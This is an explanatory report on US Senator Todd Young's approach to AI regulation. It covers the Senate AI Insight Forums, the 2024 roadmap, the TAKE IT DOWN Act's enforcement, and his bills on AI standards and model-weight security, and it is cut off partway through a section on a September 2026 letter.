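# Todd Young on AI regulation: existing laws first, then narrow fixes

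## Todd Young and the Senate's work on AI since 2023

Todd Young is a Republican senator from Indiana and one of the four senators who led the Senate's first organised attempt at AI policy, in 2023 and 2024. He has served in Congress since 2011, first in the House, and sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the technology legislation. He thinks existing law already forbids most of the harmful things people might do with AI, so Congress should fill the gaps and otherwise hold back. He came to AI through work on computer chips and research budgets, which helps explain why he so often talks about it as a contest with China.

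### Chips, research money and biotechnology

During the first Trump administration, Young and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, drafted the Endless Frontier Act, a bill to expand federal research in technologies where the United States competes with China. Young's interest began informally. In a July 2024 interview, ChinaTalk's *Sen. Young on Tech Legislation (AI, Chips, Chevron, Civil Service)*, he recalled hearing about the country's weakness in making semiconductors from national security people at social gatherings, and again in a classified briefing. He had no systematic way to compare American capacity with other countries'. He and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, later proposed a permanent federal office to make such comparisons.

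The Endless Frontier Act went through several names and lost much of its money before it became the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The chips half gave manufacturers incentives to build in the United States. The science half authorised more research through bodies such as the National Science Foundation, but Congress has to appropriate the money separately, and much of that money never came. Young told ChinaTalk that Democrats mostly supported the research funding and Republicans were mostly sceptical. He was still asking Congress to fund the science half in full in early 2025, in an essay quoted in *Todd Young's AI Playbook* (Strain, 2025).

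At a summit held by the venture capital firm a16z, Young said that his colleagues did not usually think of National Science Foundation funding as a national security investment, but that the CHIPS debate had got them used to the idea. He meant to make the same case for AI. He also served on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, and the AI danger he described most vividly was biological. In *‘You want your senators to read books’*, an October 2023 interview with Roll Call, he warned that AI combined with DNA synthesis could help people create new pathogens.

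### The choices that divide lawmakers

A recurring question in Washington's debate over AI law is whether Congress should create a single AI regulator or leave enforcement to the agencies that already oversee areas such as banking, medicines and housing. Bennet and Young discussed this in January 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *Global Technology Competition in the Age of AI* (CSIS, 2024), Bennet argues that Congress may be the wrong body to bargain with the largest technology companies on the public's behalf, and that a new agency with expert staff should do it. Young did not rule this out, but he said the structure mattered and mentioned strengthening an existing White House body as an alternative. He was inclined to adapt existing laws and hire enough AI experts that civil servants could do the adapting.

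The idea of a single AI regulator has since gained more ambitious sponsors. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a September 2026 proposal by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar for a federal agency to oversee advanced AI. Their bill would also ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Lawmakers also disagree about how binding the rules for developers should be. Under voluntary standards, a government body publishes tests and guidelines, and companies decide whether to follow them. Under licensing, a company needs the government's permission before it can release a model. A law can also fall between these, requiring a company to test its model or publish the results without letting any official block a release.

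States can pass their own AI laws while Congress debates, but a federal law can override, or preempt, them. Companies that sell nationwide tend to want one set of rules. Opponents of preemption worry that Congress will remove state protections and put little in their place.

### Nine forums without cameras

Schumer, then majority leader, launched the Senate's AI effort on 21 June 2023 with a speech hosted by CSIS (2023). He recruited two Republicans, Young and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, and one fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and the four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They started with three briefings for senators that summer, the last of which was the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. Nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts followed between September and December, on subjects from elections and copyright to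 the workforce and national security. The four senators moderated, and any other senator could come and listen.

The opening day's guest list included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, along with the heads of unions and civil rights groups. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported that Schumer began the last day by asking participants for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that advanced AI would prove disastrous for humanity. Some gave numbers, which varied widely, and others declined.

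Young had practical objections to ordinary hearings. He told a16z that in the usual process, several committees would each have held public hearings on AI. Staff would have briefed members a few hours beforehand, and members would have learned what they could from two or three hours of testimony. At CSIS he added that each member gets five minutes in front of television cameras, so hearings often become "performative". In the forums, senators and their staff sat through long conversations and took notes. Young said hearings still have a place because the public needs some view of the debate. The public saw little of the forums, although the four senators later published the participants' names and links to their written statements.

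Young said he learned that AI was not a particularly partisan issue, and that Democrats and Republicans differed only slightly over how to weigh regulation against innovation. In November 2023, after six forums, he said he had expected more disagreement about the role of government, according to MeriTalk's *Senate AI Lead Hails Bipartisan Effort Ahead of Forum on IP Copyright*. He said he also learned that colleagues who had heard the experts broadly accepted the need to regulate, but with a light touch, so as not to hold back an industry in which the United States leads.

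This second lesson is somewhat less persuasive because Young had worked for that result. He told the same a16z audience that the forums helped "keep certain colleagues honest", meaning those who might have pushed for aggressive regulation. He had also wanted the sessions to cover AI's benefits at length, and estimated that at least half the time went to them. Not every sceptic attended, either. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had stayed away from the September forum and called it a "giant cocktail party" for the technology industry.

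### Several bills in place of one

Schumer initially spoke of comprehensive AI legislation, but Young seems never to have expected it. According to the summary of Politico's August 2023 podcast *One GOP senator's case against a big AI bill*, he doubted that the Senate's work would end in a sweeping law. In January 2024, when the moderator at CSIS asked whether the result might be many bills instead of one, he answered, "That is fair to say." The four senators would distil their notes and find areas of agreement, and the committees would do the legislating.

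This made some tactical sense. According to Axios, Rounds told reporters in December 2023 that the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them, since committees would be slower to take up a bill that someone else had already claimed. Young's model was the CHIPS and Science Act. He and Schumer wrote a base bill, other members passed their own pieces through committee, and the Senate combined them on the floor. The comparison is inexact because that process produced one large law built around a base bill, and the AI group never wrote a base bill.

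Young was right about the form AI legislation would take. By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. But later that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a fairly weak measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections. Congress's method of handling AI is now also in question. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes a proposal to give the subject its own committee, while Senate Democrats debate how to set rules quickly in the next Congress.

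### The roadmap of May 2024

The four senators published their nonbinding roadmap on 15 May 2024. It is 31 pages long, and the last ten are an appendix on the forums. Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) quotes Schumer as saying that the group meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees.

The central passage on regulation in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap is close to Young's position. The group wrote that existing laws, including those on consumer protection and civil rights, need to apply consistently and effectively to AI systems and their developers, deployers and users. It added that where a law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, a system nobody can explain "may be unacceptable". The group encouraged each committee to consider looking for gaps in the laws under its jurisdiction and,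 as needed, drafting language to close them. It said the new language should ensure that regulators can get the information they need to enforce existing law.

How firmly the senators pressed the point depended on the sector:

- For critical infrastructure, they supported standards for the use of AI and asked committees to write legislation to advance them.
- In finance they endorsed a specific section of a pending bill, S. 3050, which would direct a study of regulatory gaps. They also wanted legislation to ensure that financial firms use accurate and representative data in their models and that regulators have the tools to enforce the law.
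- On housing they asked committees only to investigate opportunities and risks, while "recognizing the utility of existing laws and regulations".
- For procurement, they said the government must ensure proper testing of the AI systems it buys, and should buy more quickly from suppliers whose systems meet the standards.

In the roadmap, the senators accepted that Congress might need to impose requirements on high-risk uses of AI case by case, such as transparency, explainability or testing. For powerful systems in general, they urged companies to test thoroughly and not to release anything that fails industry standards. They also asked committees to consider a "risk regime" based on what a system can do, while protecting trade secrets and leaving room for innovation. Forum participants had suggested other criteria, such as the amount of computation behind a model or its purpose. The senators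 did not propose a licence or a new agency, but they asked committees to work out which circumstances would justify *requiring* an evaluation before release, so the document Young signed does not rule out something stronger than voluntary standards.

The senators were much more definite about money. They wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI research and innovation outside defence, and emergency appropriations to close the gap between current spending and that target. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, co-chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Robert Work, a longtime Pentagon official. According to Indiana Public Media, the commission's schedule was $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. The priorities included the unfunded research accounts of the CHIPS and Science Act, the bill Young had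 started with. Young conceded to ChinaTalk that members needed more clarity about what the money would buy.

### Too vague, too close to industry

Technology companies welcomed the roadmap, but most civil society groups did not. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had taken part in the forums and helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made both main complaints. In a statement collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), he said the senators had paid lip service to civil rights and accountability while making "deep giveaways" to defence projects. He also found it telling that the groups most opposed to governing AI were celebrating.

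Young had already responded to the charge of vagueness at a press briefing the day before the roadmap was published. According to Digital Arizona News' *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*, he said the roadmap was highly specific for a document of its size and scope, and added, "Where vagueness was required to come to an agreement, we embrace vagueness."

The roadmap's text partly supports Young's defence. Some of the coverage also understated what the roadmap contains. The article with Young's defence states that it never mentions open-source AI, but the senators asked committees to study how the release of open and closed models differs. The roadmap is much more detailed on some subjects than on others. The pages on research funding cite many bill numbers and named programmes, while on discrimination the senators acknowledged that "some have concerns" about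 disparate impact and encouraged committees to explore how AI affects different groups.

The charge of closeness to industry is harder to settle. The roadmap's appendix lists 31 participants in the first forum, of whom 15 worked for technology companies and three led unions. Critics also attended, including Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. She told Roll Call that industry groups had pushed strongly for innovation in the discussions, ahead of protections for people whom the technology might marginalise. Attendance lists cannot show whose arguments persuaded the senators, but the roadmap does include a figure and a schedule of priorities for the research money industry requested, and neither for Wiley's concerns.

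Venkatasubramanian replied to Young that embracing vagueness amounts to saying "the status quo is just fine". Young would accept part of that, since he thinks existing law already includes most of what AI requires. The roadmap gave no committee a deadline for finding out where existing law falls short.

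## How existing law would be applied and its gaps filled

Young publicly set out most of his approach between August and November 2023. Under it, agencies would apply existing prohibitions to AI, and their expert staff would notice where a law falls short. The congressional committee responsible for that law would then write a narrow fix.

### From old prohibitions to narrow bills

In his August 2023 interview with Politico, Young assigned most of the work to the agencies and expected the Senate to provide the staff and resources they would need to carry out existing laws. The law firm Akin's *All Eyes on Senate AI Forums* (2023) quotes him as saying that many of these laws "merely need to be applied to current and to future circumstances", which would take "ongoing vigilance from the agencies".

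At an AI forum held by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) the following month, Young said that most of the things people worry about with AI are "already against the law" and that the challenge was to apply those prohibitions to new circumstances. In October he gave Roll Call the examples of invasion of privacy and racial discrimination in banking.

A bank that turns down applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a loan officer or a computer model made the decision. The existing prohibition is enough, but to enforce it the regulator needs staff who can examine the model and work out why it rejected those applicants, which may be hard if the bank itself does not know.

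Young told Roll Call that there would be some gaps in existing law. At an Axios event in November, he said closing them would mean drafting new regulations and sometimes having Congress adjust a statute, according to MeriTalk. He called it "a key point" that individual agencies need enough ongoing expertise to draft those regulations and deal with AI companies.

The Washington Times (2023) quoted Young in October as saying that most senators saw "some fairly obvious, rifle-shot legislative initiatives" that Congress would have to tackle regardless of election-year politics. His example was a narrow bill on AI in elections.

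Young gives no figure to support the word "most", and a prohibition does little for someone who never learns that a model rejected her. A bill he wrote with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, would partly address the second problem. According to Giant FM's *Young, Schatz Introduce Bill to Raise Awareness*, it would create a public campaign to inform people about their legal rights with respect to AI and how to spot deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. The campaign would also advertise jobs for AI specialists, including in the federal government.

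### Rules about conduct

Young prefers laws he calls technology-agnostic, which forbid a kind of conduct whatever tool a person uses. He told a16z that the United States became a good place to develop technology partly because its laws reflect its values and apply to a technology only when someone uses it to do something prohibited. He said such laws "normally don't even mention the technology", so the government does not favour one kind of product over another. He allowed for rare exceptions where someone makes a compelling case.

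Applying existing law also spares lawmakers from having to define AI, since a law against discriminatory lending, for example, doesn't need a definition of it. When Young spoke at Notre Dame's law school in April 2024, a professor asked about the many things the term can mean. Young conceded that he and his colleagues had no agreed working definitions, according to The Observer's *‘Rapid advancements in every realm’*.

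The history is more mixed than Young suggests. At the same event he said that not every member of Congress knows exactly how aeroplanes work, "but we still regulate them". Aviation, though, has its own regulator, which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Nuclear power also has its own regulator, and Young has used nuclear technology as a comparison for reducing AI's gravest risks.

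His other main reason for restraint is that regulation might prevent beneficial advances. At Notre Dame he talked about eradicating cancer and Alzheimer's disease, then asked the audience to imagine these things never happening because lawmakers ignored "the opportunity cost of over regulating". He said the chief executive of Eli Lilly, the Indiana drug company, had told him that every drug in its pipeline depended on existing AI technology. Patients who miss out on a cure because of a rule will rarely know which rule to blame, so legislators may well give such losses too little weight.

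This is a good reason to consider the harm a rule could do, but it does not show how much regulation is too much. Lilly built its pipeline in an industry where new drugs need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale. The argument is also stronger against broad rules on developing AI than against narrow rules on using it, since stopping a bank from using a biased lending model does not delay cures.

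Young also doubts that Congress knows enough to write good AI rules early. He urged humility at the Chamber's forum and was blunter with a16z, saying that some members had not studied the subject and needed to hear that AI is not an extension of social media. He said others were probably using the occasion to try to pass bills "they had prepared two decades ago", and admitted that he had done the same on other issues.

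Young does not think markets can solve every problem. At Notre Dame, the moderator, Adam White of the American Enterprise Institute, asked him why the private sector could not handle these concerns. Young replied that some of White's colleagues at the institute did not understand market failure. He made the same complaint about the Wall Street Journal's editorial page, and said it was a "quirky, libertarian impulse" to deny how well public research pays. He was defending government funding for chips and research rather than rules for AI. But economists also use market failure to justify regulation, since a company that does not pay for the harm its product causes has less reason to prevent it.

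### Experts in every agency

At the Chamber's forum, Young opposed a new agency for AI, but he did not rule one out when he discussed the idea with Bennet a few months later. He wanted a more agile system, in which the government might bring in outside experts for short periods. He told a16z that he also wanted "some resident expertise within the White House" that other departments could consult, and more experts in every agency who could talk to businesses and consumers about AI in that agency's field.

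A banking regulator already knows how lenders behave and what the lending laws require. Teaching its staff about AI may be easier than teaching one group of AI specialists about banking, medicines and housing. The free-market R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) makes a related argument, that policymakers should start with the regulations that 434 federal departments already enforce. It points out that the country had no "Federal Internet Agency" during the digital revolution.

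Spreading experts across hundreds of agencies would mean they all compete with AI companies for the same people, and a harm on the boundary between two agencies' responsibilities may be handled by neither. Young would address the competition for staff with better pay and more flexible hiring. He told ChinaTalk that the FDA and the Treasury already attract talented staff, and agreed that the special rules behind the CHIPS Act's programme office might suit other parts of government. The FDA is an awkward model for someone who favours light regulation, since much of its expertise goes into deciding which products companies may sell.

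The Trump administration then spent much of 2025 shrinking the federal workforce, which was not the expansion Young had called for. Agencies may have protected their AI specialists, so the overall cuts do not show whether agencies now have more or fewer of them than in 2024.

Young has kept looking for ways to supply expertise centrally. A bill he wrote with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to help agencies develop voluntary best practices, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he asked for formal talks between the National Security Council, AI developers and cyber experts.

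### Sexual deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The harm from fake nudes has gone through the whole sequence. In October 2023, reports emerged that high school students were using "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, on pictures of their classmates. Victims and their families then testified to Congress, as Beck describes in *Fake Images and Real Victims*.

Existing law already covered part of the problem. Every state has some protection against people sharing intimate images without consent, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025). In 2022, Congress gave victims a federal right to sue. But the federal law does not explicitly mention digitally created or altered images, and it is unsettled whether victims of deepfakes can use it, according to the Congressional Research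 Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Some states, such as New York, had expressly included such images in their own laws.

A second gap was in the law covering websites. Section 230 of the Communications Act protects online services from much of the liability for what their users post. The law firm Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025) describes it as a major barrier to holding platforms responsible for intimate images.

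Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, co-sponsored it. Giant FM, a local Indiana outlet, listed the bill among Young's AI priorities when it passed the Commerce Committee in 2024 and described it as building on existing federal law, though Young did not lead the effort. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

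The act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable adult without consent, whether the images are real or fake. Prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the images are not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years, or three under separate offences that protect children. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

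Platforms that host users' content must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Congress gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. The Justice Department prosecutes the crimes, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, enforces the duty to remove images.

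Most of the act fits Young's idea of technology-agnostic law, because the central wrong is publishing intimate images of people against their will. Its definition of a fake covers any technological means, including AI. But the act departs from his idea by treating fakes as separate offences and setting lower maximum sentences for threatening to publish them than for threatening to publish real images.

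In Beck's account, the pressure to fill this gap came from news reports and victims' testimony, not from the agency experts whom Young's approach expects to notice holes in the law. Almost every state had passed some law on deepfakes before Congress acted. Young seems to accept that states have a role here. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard* (2026), he favours a federal standard for AI but gave state deepfake laws as an example of what it may have to accommodate.

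### The first year of enforcement

The first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act partly supports Young's view that existing law already covers most harms. James Strahler, an Ohio man, used AI to make sexual images of women he knew, and he harassed the women and their mothers. His guilty plea was announced in April 2026, according to the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). He admitted the new offence of publishing digital forgeries, but also the older offences of cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026).

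A judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years, 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported. He faced one count under the Take It Down Act, which carries at most two years, so most of the sentence must have come from older laws. But older laws had not stopped him at first. Local police arrested him, charged him with a municipal offence and served him with a protection order. Three months later, Beck writes, a colleague of one victim began receiving the images.

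By July 2026 federal prosecutors had charged at least two more men. In June the government also used the act to seize websites that published sexual deepfakes of famous women, as the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries* announced. It is less clear how much the act will help when a classmate or former partner targets a single victim. One expert told A&E that the behaviour is too widespread for federal prosecutors to take every case.

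The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints. Its chairman had written to 15 large platforms the week before to remind them of the deadline. The FTC then warned 12 companies offering nudify tools that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. The companies could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September the agency was still urging people to report platforms that missed the 48-hour limit (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

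Some critics think the fix is much too broad. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that the harm is serious but calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". The act's incentives give this argument some force. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful image up, but the act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. With only two days to decide, many platforms will probably delete whatever they are unsure about.

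### Congress without Chevron deference

Young's approach depends on applying older statutes to AI, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court made that harder for agencies. Its decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended Chevron deference, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An agency can still read an older statute as covering AI, but if a company sues, the judge interprets the statute and need not accept the agency's view.

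Justice Elena Kagan dissented from the Supreme Court decision that ended Chevron deference. Less than two weeks later, ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider told Young that she had cited AI as something very difficult to legislate on without Chevron. Young understood the worry to be that government could not adjust policy "nimbly enough" as it learned more about the technology, and he called this "a fair concern". He had still supported ending Chevron because he thought the government had grown too large and too out of touch with the people he represents.

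Young said Congress would have to do more. Agencies would hire more AI experts, who would tell members of Congress about gaps in the law, and committees would hold more oversight hearings. He admitted that, even with a seat on the Commerce Committee, he had little incentive to get to know the Commerce Department's experts. He also thought Congress had been wrong to close the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise it on technology.

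Young expected the ruling to change how members of Congress behave. They can no longer pass vague laws and leave the administration to work out the details, so they have to do that themselves. In return, agencies are less able to override what they write. If members fail to do this work, he said, the public will hold them accountable.

Young's emphasis changed. In 2023 he relied on vigilant agencies, and he put new regulations first when he described the work at the Axios event. By July 2024 he expected committees to make the legislative fixes, with agencies adjusting the rules only "occasionally". He had supported removing a power that would have been useful under his original approach.

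The incentive he described may be real, but it has produced little AI law so far. Congress did not pass the election legislation he had thought obvious before the 2024 vote. In August 2026 the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A month later McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but might not manage it quickly.

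The TAKE IT DOWN Act was close to a best case for Congress. The victims were sympathetic, the First Lady supported the bill, and almost no one opposed it in the final votes. Few other gaps in the law will attract that much agreement. Even so, it took about 19 months to get from the first reports about high school students to the president's signature, and platforms then had another year to comply.

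Congress also left unclear whether platforms must remove deepfakes. The criminal part of the act distinguishes intimate images from digital forgeries, but the part on removal mentions only intimate images. The Congressional Research Service describes one reading under which platforms would not have to remove deepfakes and another under which they would. In its letters to the nudify companies, the FTC assumes the second reading. Under Chevron, a court might have deferred to the FTC. Now a judge would have to decide independently, and if the FTC lost, Congress would need to pass another fix.

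## What Young proposes for the most capable AI models

Young's preference for existing law works less well for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anyone who used one to make a biological weapon would already be breaking the law, but prosecuting them afterwards would not help the victims. Young accepts that such dangers need separate attention. He wants the government to develop tests for these models, help companies guard them against theft and talk regularly with their developers. His bills would not require developers to take part in any of this.

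### A low risk worth hedging

At the a16z summit, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, asked Young for his p(doom), meaning his estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Young had asked Casado the same question at one of the Senate forums. Young said the probability was "low, but not non-existent", and admitted that his optimism influenced his answer. He said most doomsday scenarios are unlikely but would do great harm, so the country needs to hedge against them. He thought the first step was to study them much better, before taking action that might deprive humanity of AI's benefits.

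Young thinks many of these scenarios are fantasy and perhaps "a couple" are real. His own examples are mostly biological. He described the engineered pathogens to Roll Call in 2023, and WISH-TV's *Young: Expect legislation on AI in early 2024* reports that he also raised the possibility of a terrorist organisation such as Hamas using AI to engineer a bioweapon. At Notre Dame the following April, he spoke of "black swan" risks, or unforeseen threats, such as AI making it easier to develop superbugs. The Observer reported that he then mentioned his bill with Maria Cantwell on AI standards.

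Casado also asked whether a catastrophe was more likely with AI or without it. Young expected some "unsteadiness" in the short run, while people learned how the systems work and developed countermeasures, but thought AI could reduce the risk in the long run. This fits slightly awkwardly with studying threats first. If the early years are the most dangerous, protection matters most then, and studying a threat doesn't prevent harm until someone acts on the results. But Young has a point about acting in ignorance, since a rule aimed at the wrong capability could slow useful research without stopping an attack.

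Some of his colleagues wanted to move faster. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that a handful of lawmakers planned to press the issue of existential risk because the Senate roadmap had largely avoided it. One of them, Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, complained that the United States had taken no regulatory action against uses of AI that could have "existential" consequences.

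### The Future of AI Innovation Act

Cantwell and Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 18 April 2024, with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. They based parts of it on recommendations from the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that an earlier bill of theirs created.

The bill's main purpose is to give a legal basis to the government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration had launched it two months earlier as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Writing the office into law would make it harder for a later administration to close or reshape it. Axios' *Senators to unveil AI innovation bill* (2024) reported that the bill would also authorise the institute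 to hire full-time staff. As with the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

CAISI would work with companies and other agencies on voluntary standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*, these would cover performance benchmarks, evaluations and documentation of AI systems. Suppose two developers each say their model gives no serious help to someone trying to make a pathogen. If each wrote its own test, outsiders could not easily compare the results. A common test would let them do so, which would help a hospital or government department choose between the two models.

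The bill would also create testbeds, shared facilities for trying out AI systems. NIST, the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department and private companies would run them together. Companies could use them to test what their models can and cannot do, and the partners would develop tools for assessing security risks. Scientists at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which has a nuclear weapons programme, can probably judge whether a model's answer about weapons is dangerous better than most software engineers can. Other testbeds would use AI to discover new materials or combine it with robotics and quantum computing.

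The bill's three other main provisions have less to do with dangerous models:

- Prize competitions would reward AI solutions to particular problems, from chip design to ship propulsion and detecting fentanyl at the border.
- Federal science agencies would publish curated datasets, which might especially help small businesses that lack data of their own.
- The United States would form a coalition with allies on AI standards and set up joint research with scientific institutions abroad.

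Young had told a16z that the United States should develop standards with its allies for a few "platform technologies", including AI and synthetic biology, because he thought China might set them otherwise. The prizes and datasets are closer to his earlier work on research funding. They also give technology companies reasons to support a bill that would make a government testing body permanent.

Under the bill, CAISI could not make a company take part in testing or stop it from releasing a model, whatever the test results. The roadmap that Young signed a month later went a little further by asking committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release.

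### The same institute under a new name

In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* described the change as reflecting the Trump administration's move away from AI safety and towards rapid AI growth. The renamed centre was to be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on 26 February 2026, and Young presented it differently. In 2024 he had said it would encourage innovation "while accounting for potential risks" and reflect "our democratic values". In his office's release, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), he referred to "American values" and did not mention risks. His office added that the new version reflected President Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding"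 of the centre. His office also left civil society out of the list of partners, although the committee's release included it.

The substance seems to have changed much less. The sponsors' summaries from 2024 and 2026 list the same five provisions and describe the centre's work on benchmarks, evaluations and documentation in almost the same words. The later summary adds biotechnology to the possible subjects for prizes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* still uses the old name, "NIST AI Safety Institute", in a heading about authorising the centre. But the centre's purpose could still affect its work. Its staff could write benchmarks that mainly help companies sell their products, or ones that test for dangerous abilities, and either would be consistent with the summaries.

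The Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the first bill on 31 July 2024, but the bill went no further, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Its supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Axios reported that this failed amid resistance from a few Senate Republicans. One of them, Ted Cruz, now chairs the committee, which would have to approve the new version. There is no sign that the committee has acted on the new version since February.

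Another bill could give CAISI its legal basis. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, which would establish the centre to evaluate frontier models. The bill would also require large developers to plan for severe cybersecurity harms and let auditors check that they follow the plans, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. It is more controversial than Young's bill because it would override some state laws.

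### The 2024 report of a licensing plan

On the day Cantwell and Young first introduced their bill, IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, published a short news item that gave a very different account of their plans. *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for 'advanced' AI systems* (2024) cited Politico as reporting that the pair would propose a licensing regime for deploying advanced models, which would be far stricter than anything else Young has supported.

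The bill they introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), did not do this. Its listed purposes are to establish standards, metrics and evaluation tools, support research and promote innovation. Axios reported on the bill the same day and also described the standards as voluntary.

The mistake may have come from confusion with a second proposal made that week, which IAPP's item mentioned in its next sentence, also citing Politico. Romney and three other senators had sent a framework for extreme AI risks to Young and the rest of the Senate's AI working group. The Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* says the framework would establish federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models, which is much closer to licensing. MeriTalk's *Senate AI Action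 Targets Risks, Private Sector Help* treated the two as separate proposals with different sponsors.

Alternatively, Politico may have described an earlier draft. IAPP's summary is too brief to show which explanation is right, so it is weak evidence that Young ever favoured licensing, and both versions of the bill are evidence against it.

### A security playbook from the NSA

Young's other main bill on frontier models is meant to protect them from theft. In 2025 he and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat who sits with him on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. It would direct the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive government networks and gathers foreign intelligence, to write an AI security playbook, according to *Young, Kelly Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Young's office. Two Republicans and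 two Democrats introduced a companion bill in the House.

The most important thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training, and can try to remove its safeguards. The NSA would advise companies on protecting weights, vetting staff, controlling access to networks and countering espionage. It would have to interview experts, visit companies' AI development sites and review the companies' published safety frameworks. It would report to the congressional intelligence committees within 180 days and again within a year, and release a public version of the final report.

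The U.S. Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) comes closer than Young's speeches to defining which AI systems worry him. It covers systems that the NSA's director thinks would pose "a grave national security threat" if someone acquired or stole them. Its examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in fields such as biological and nuclear matters, cyberattacks, persuasion and self-improvement. This is an exception to Young's preference for technology-agnostic law, though a modest one, because the definition only sets the scope of the advice.

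The bill is narrower than the list of dangers suggests. It deals with theft and sabotage by foreign governments and other well-resourced attackers, but not with a customer who gets help with a weapon or a developer that deliberately releases a dangerous model. Voluntary advice may work better against theft than against those problems, since a company has good commercial reasons to keep its weights secret. But the company may still spend too little on security, because it would not bear all the losses if a thief used its model to attack a hospital. Young has criticised other conservatives for overlooking this sort of market failure.

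### The letter to Marco Rubio

On 24 September 2026 Young wrote to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. In the second role, Rubio runs the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy across the government. Young warned that attackers using AI could target hospitals, electric grids and other infrastructure.

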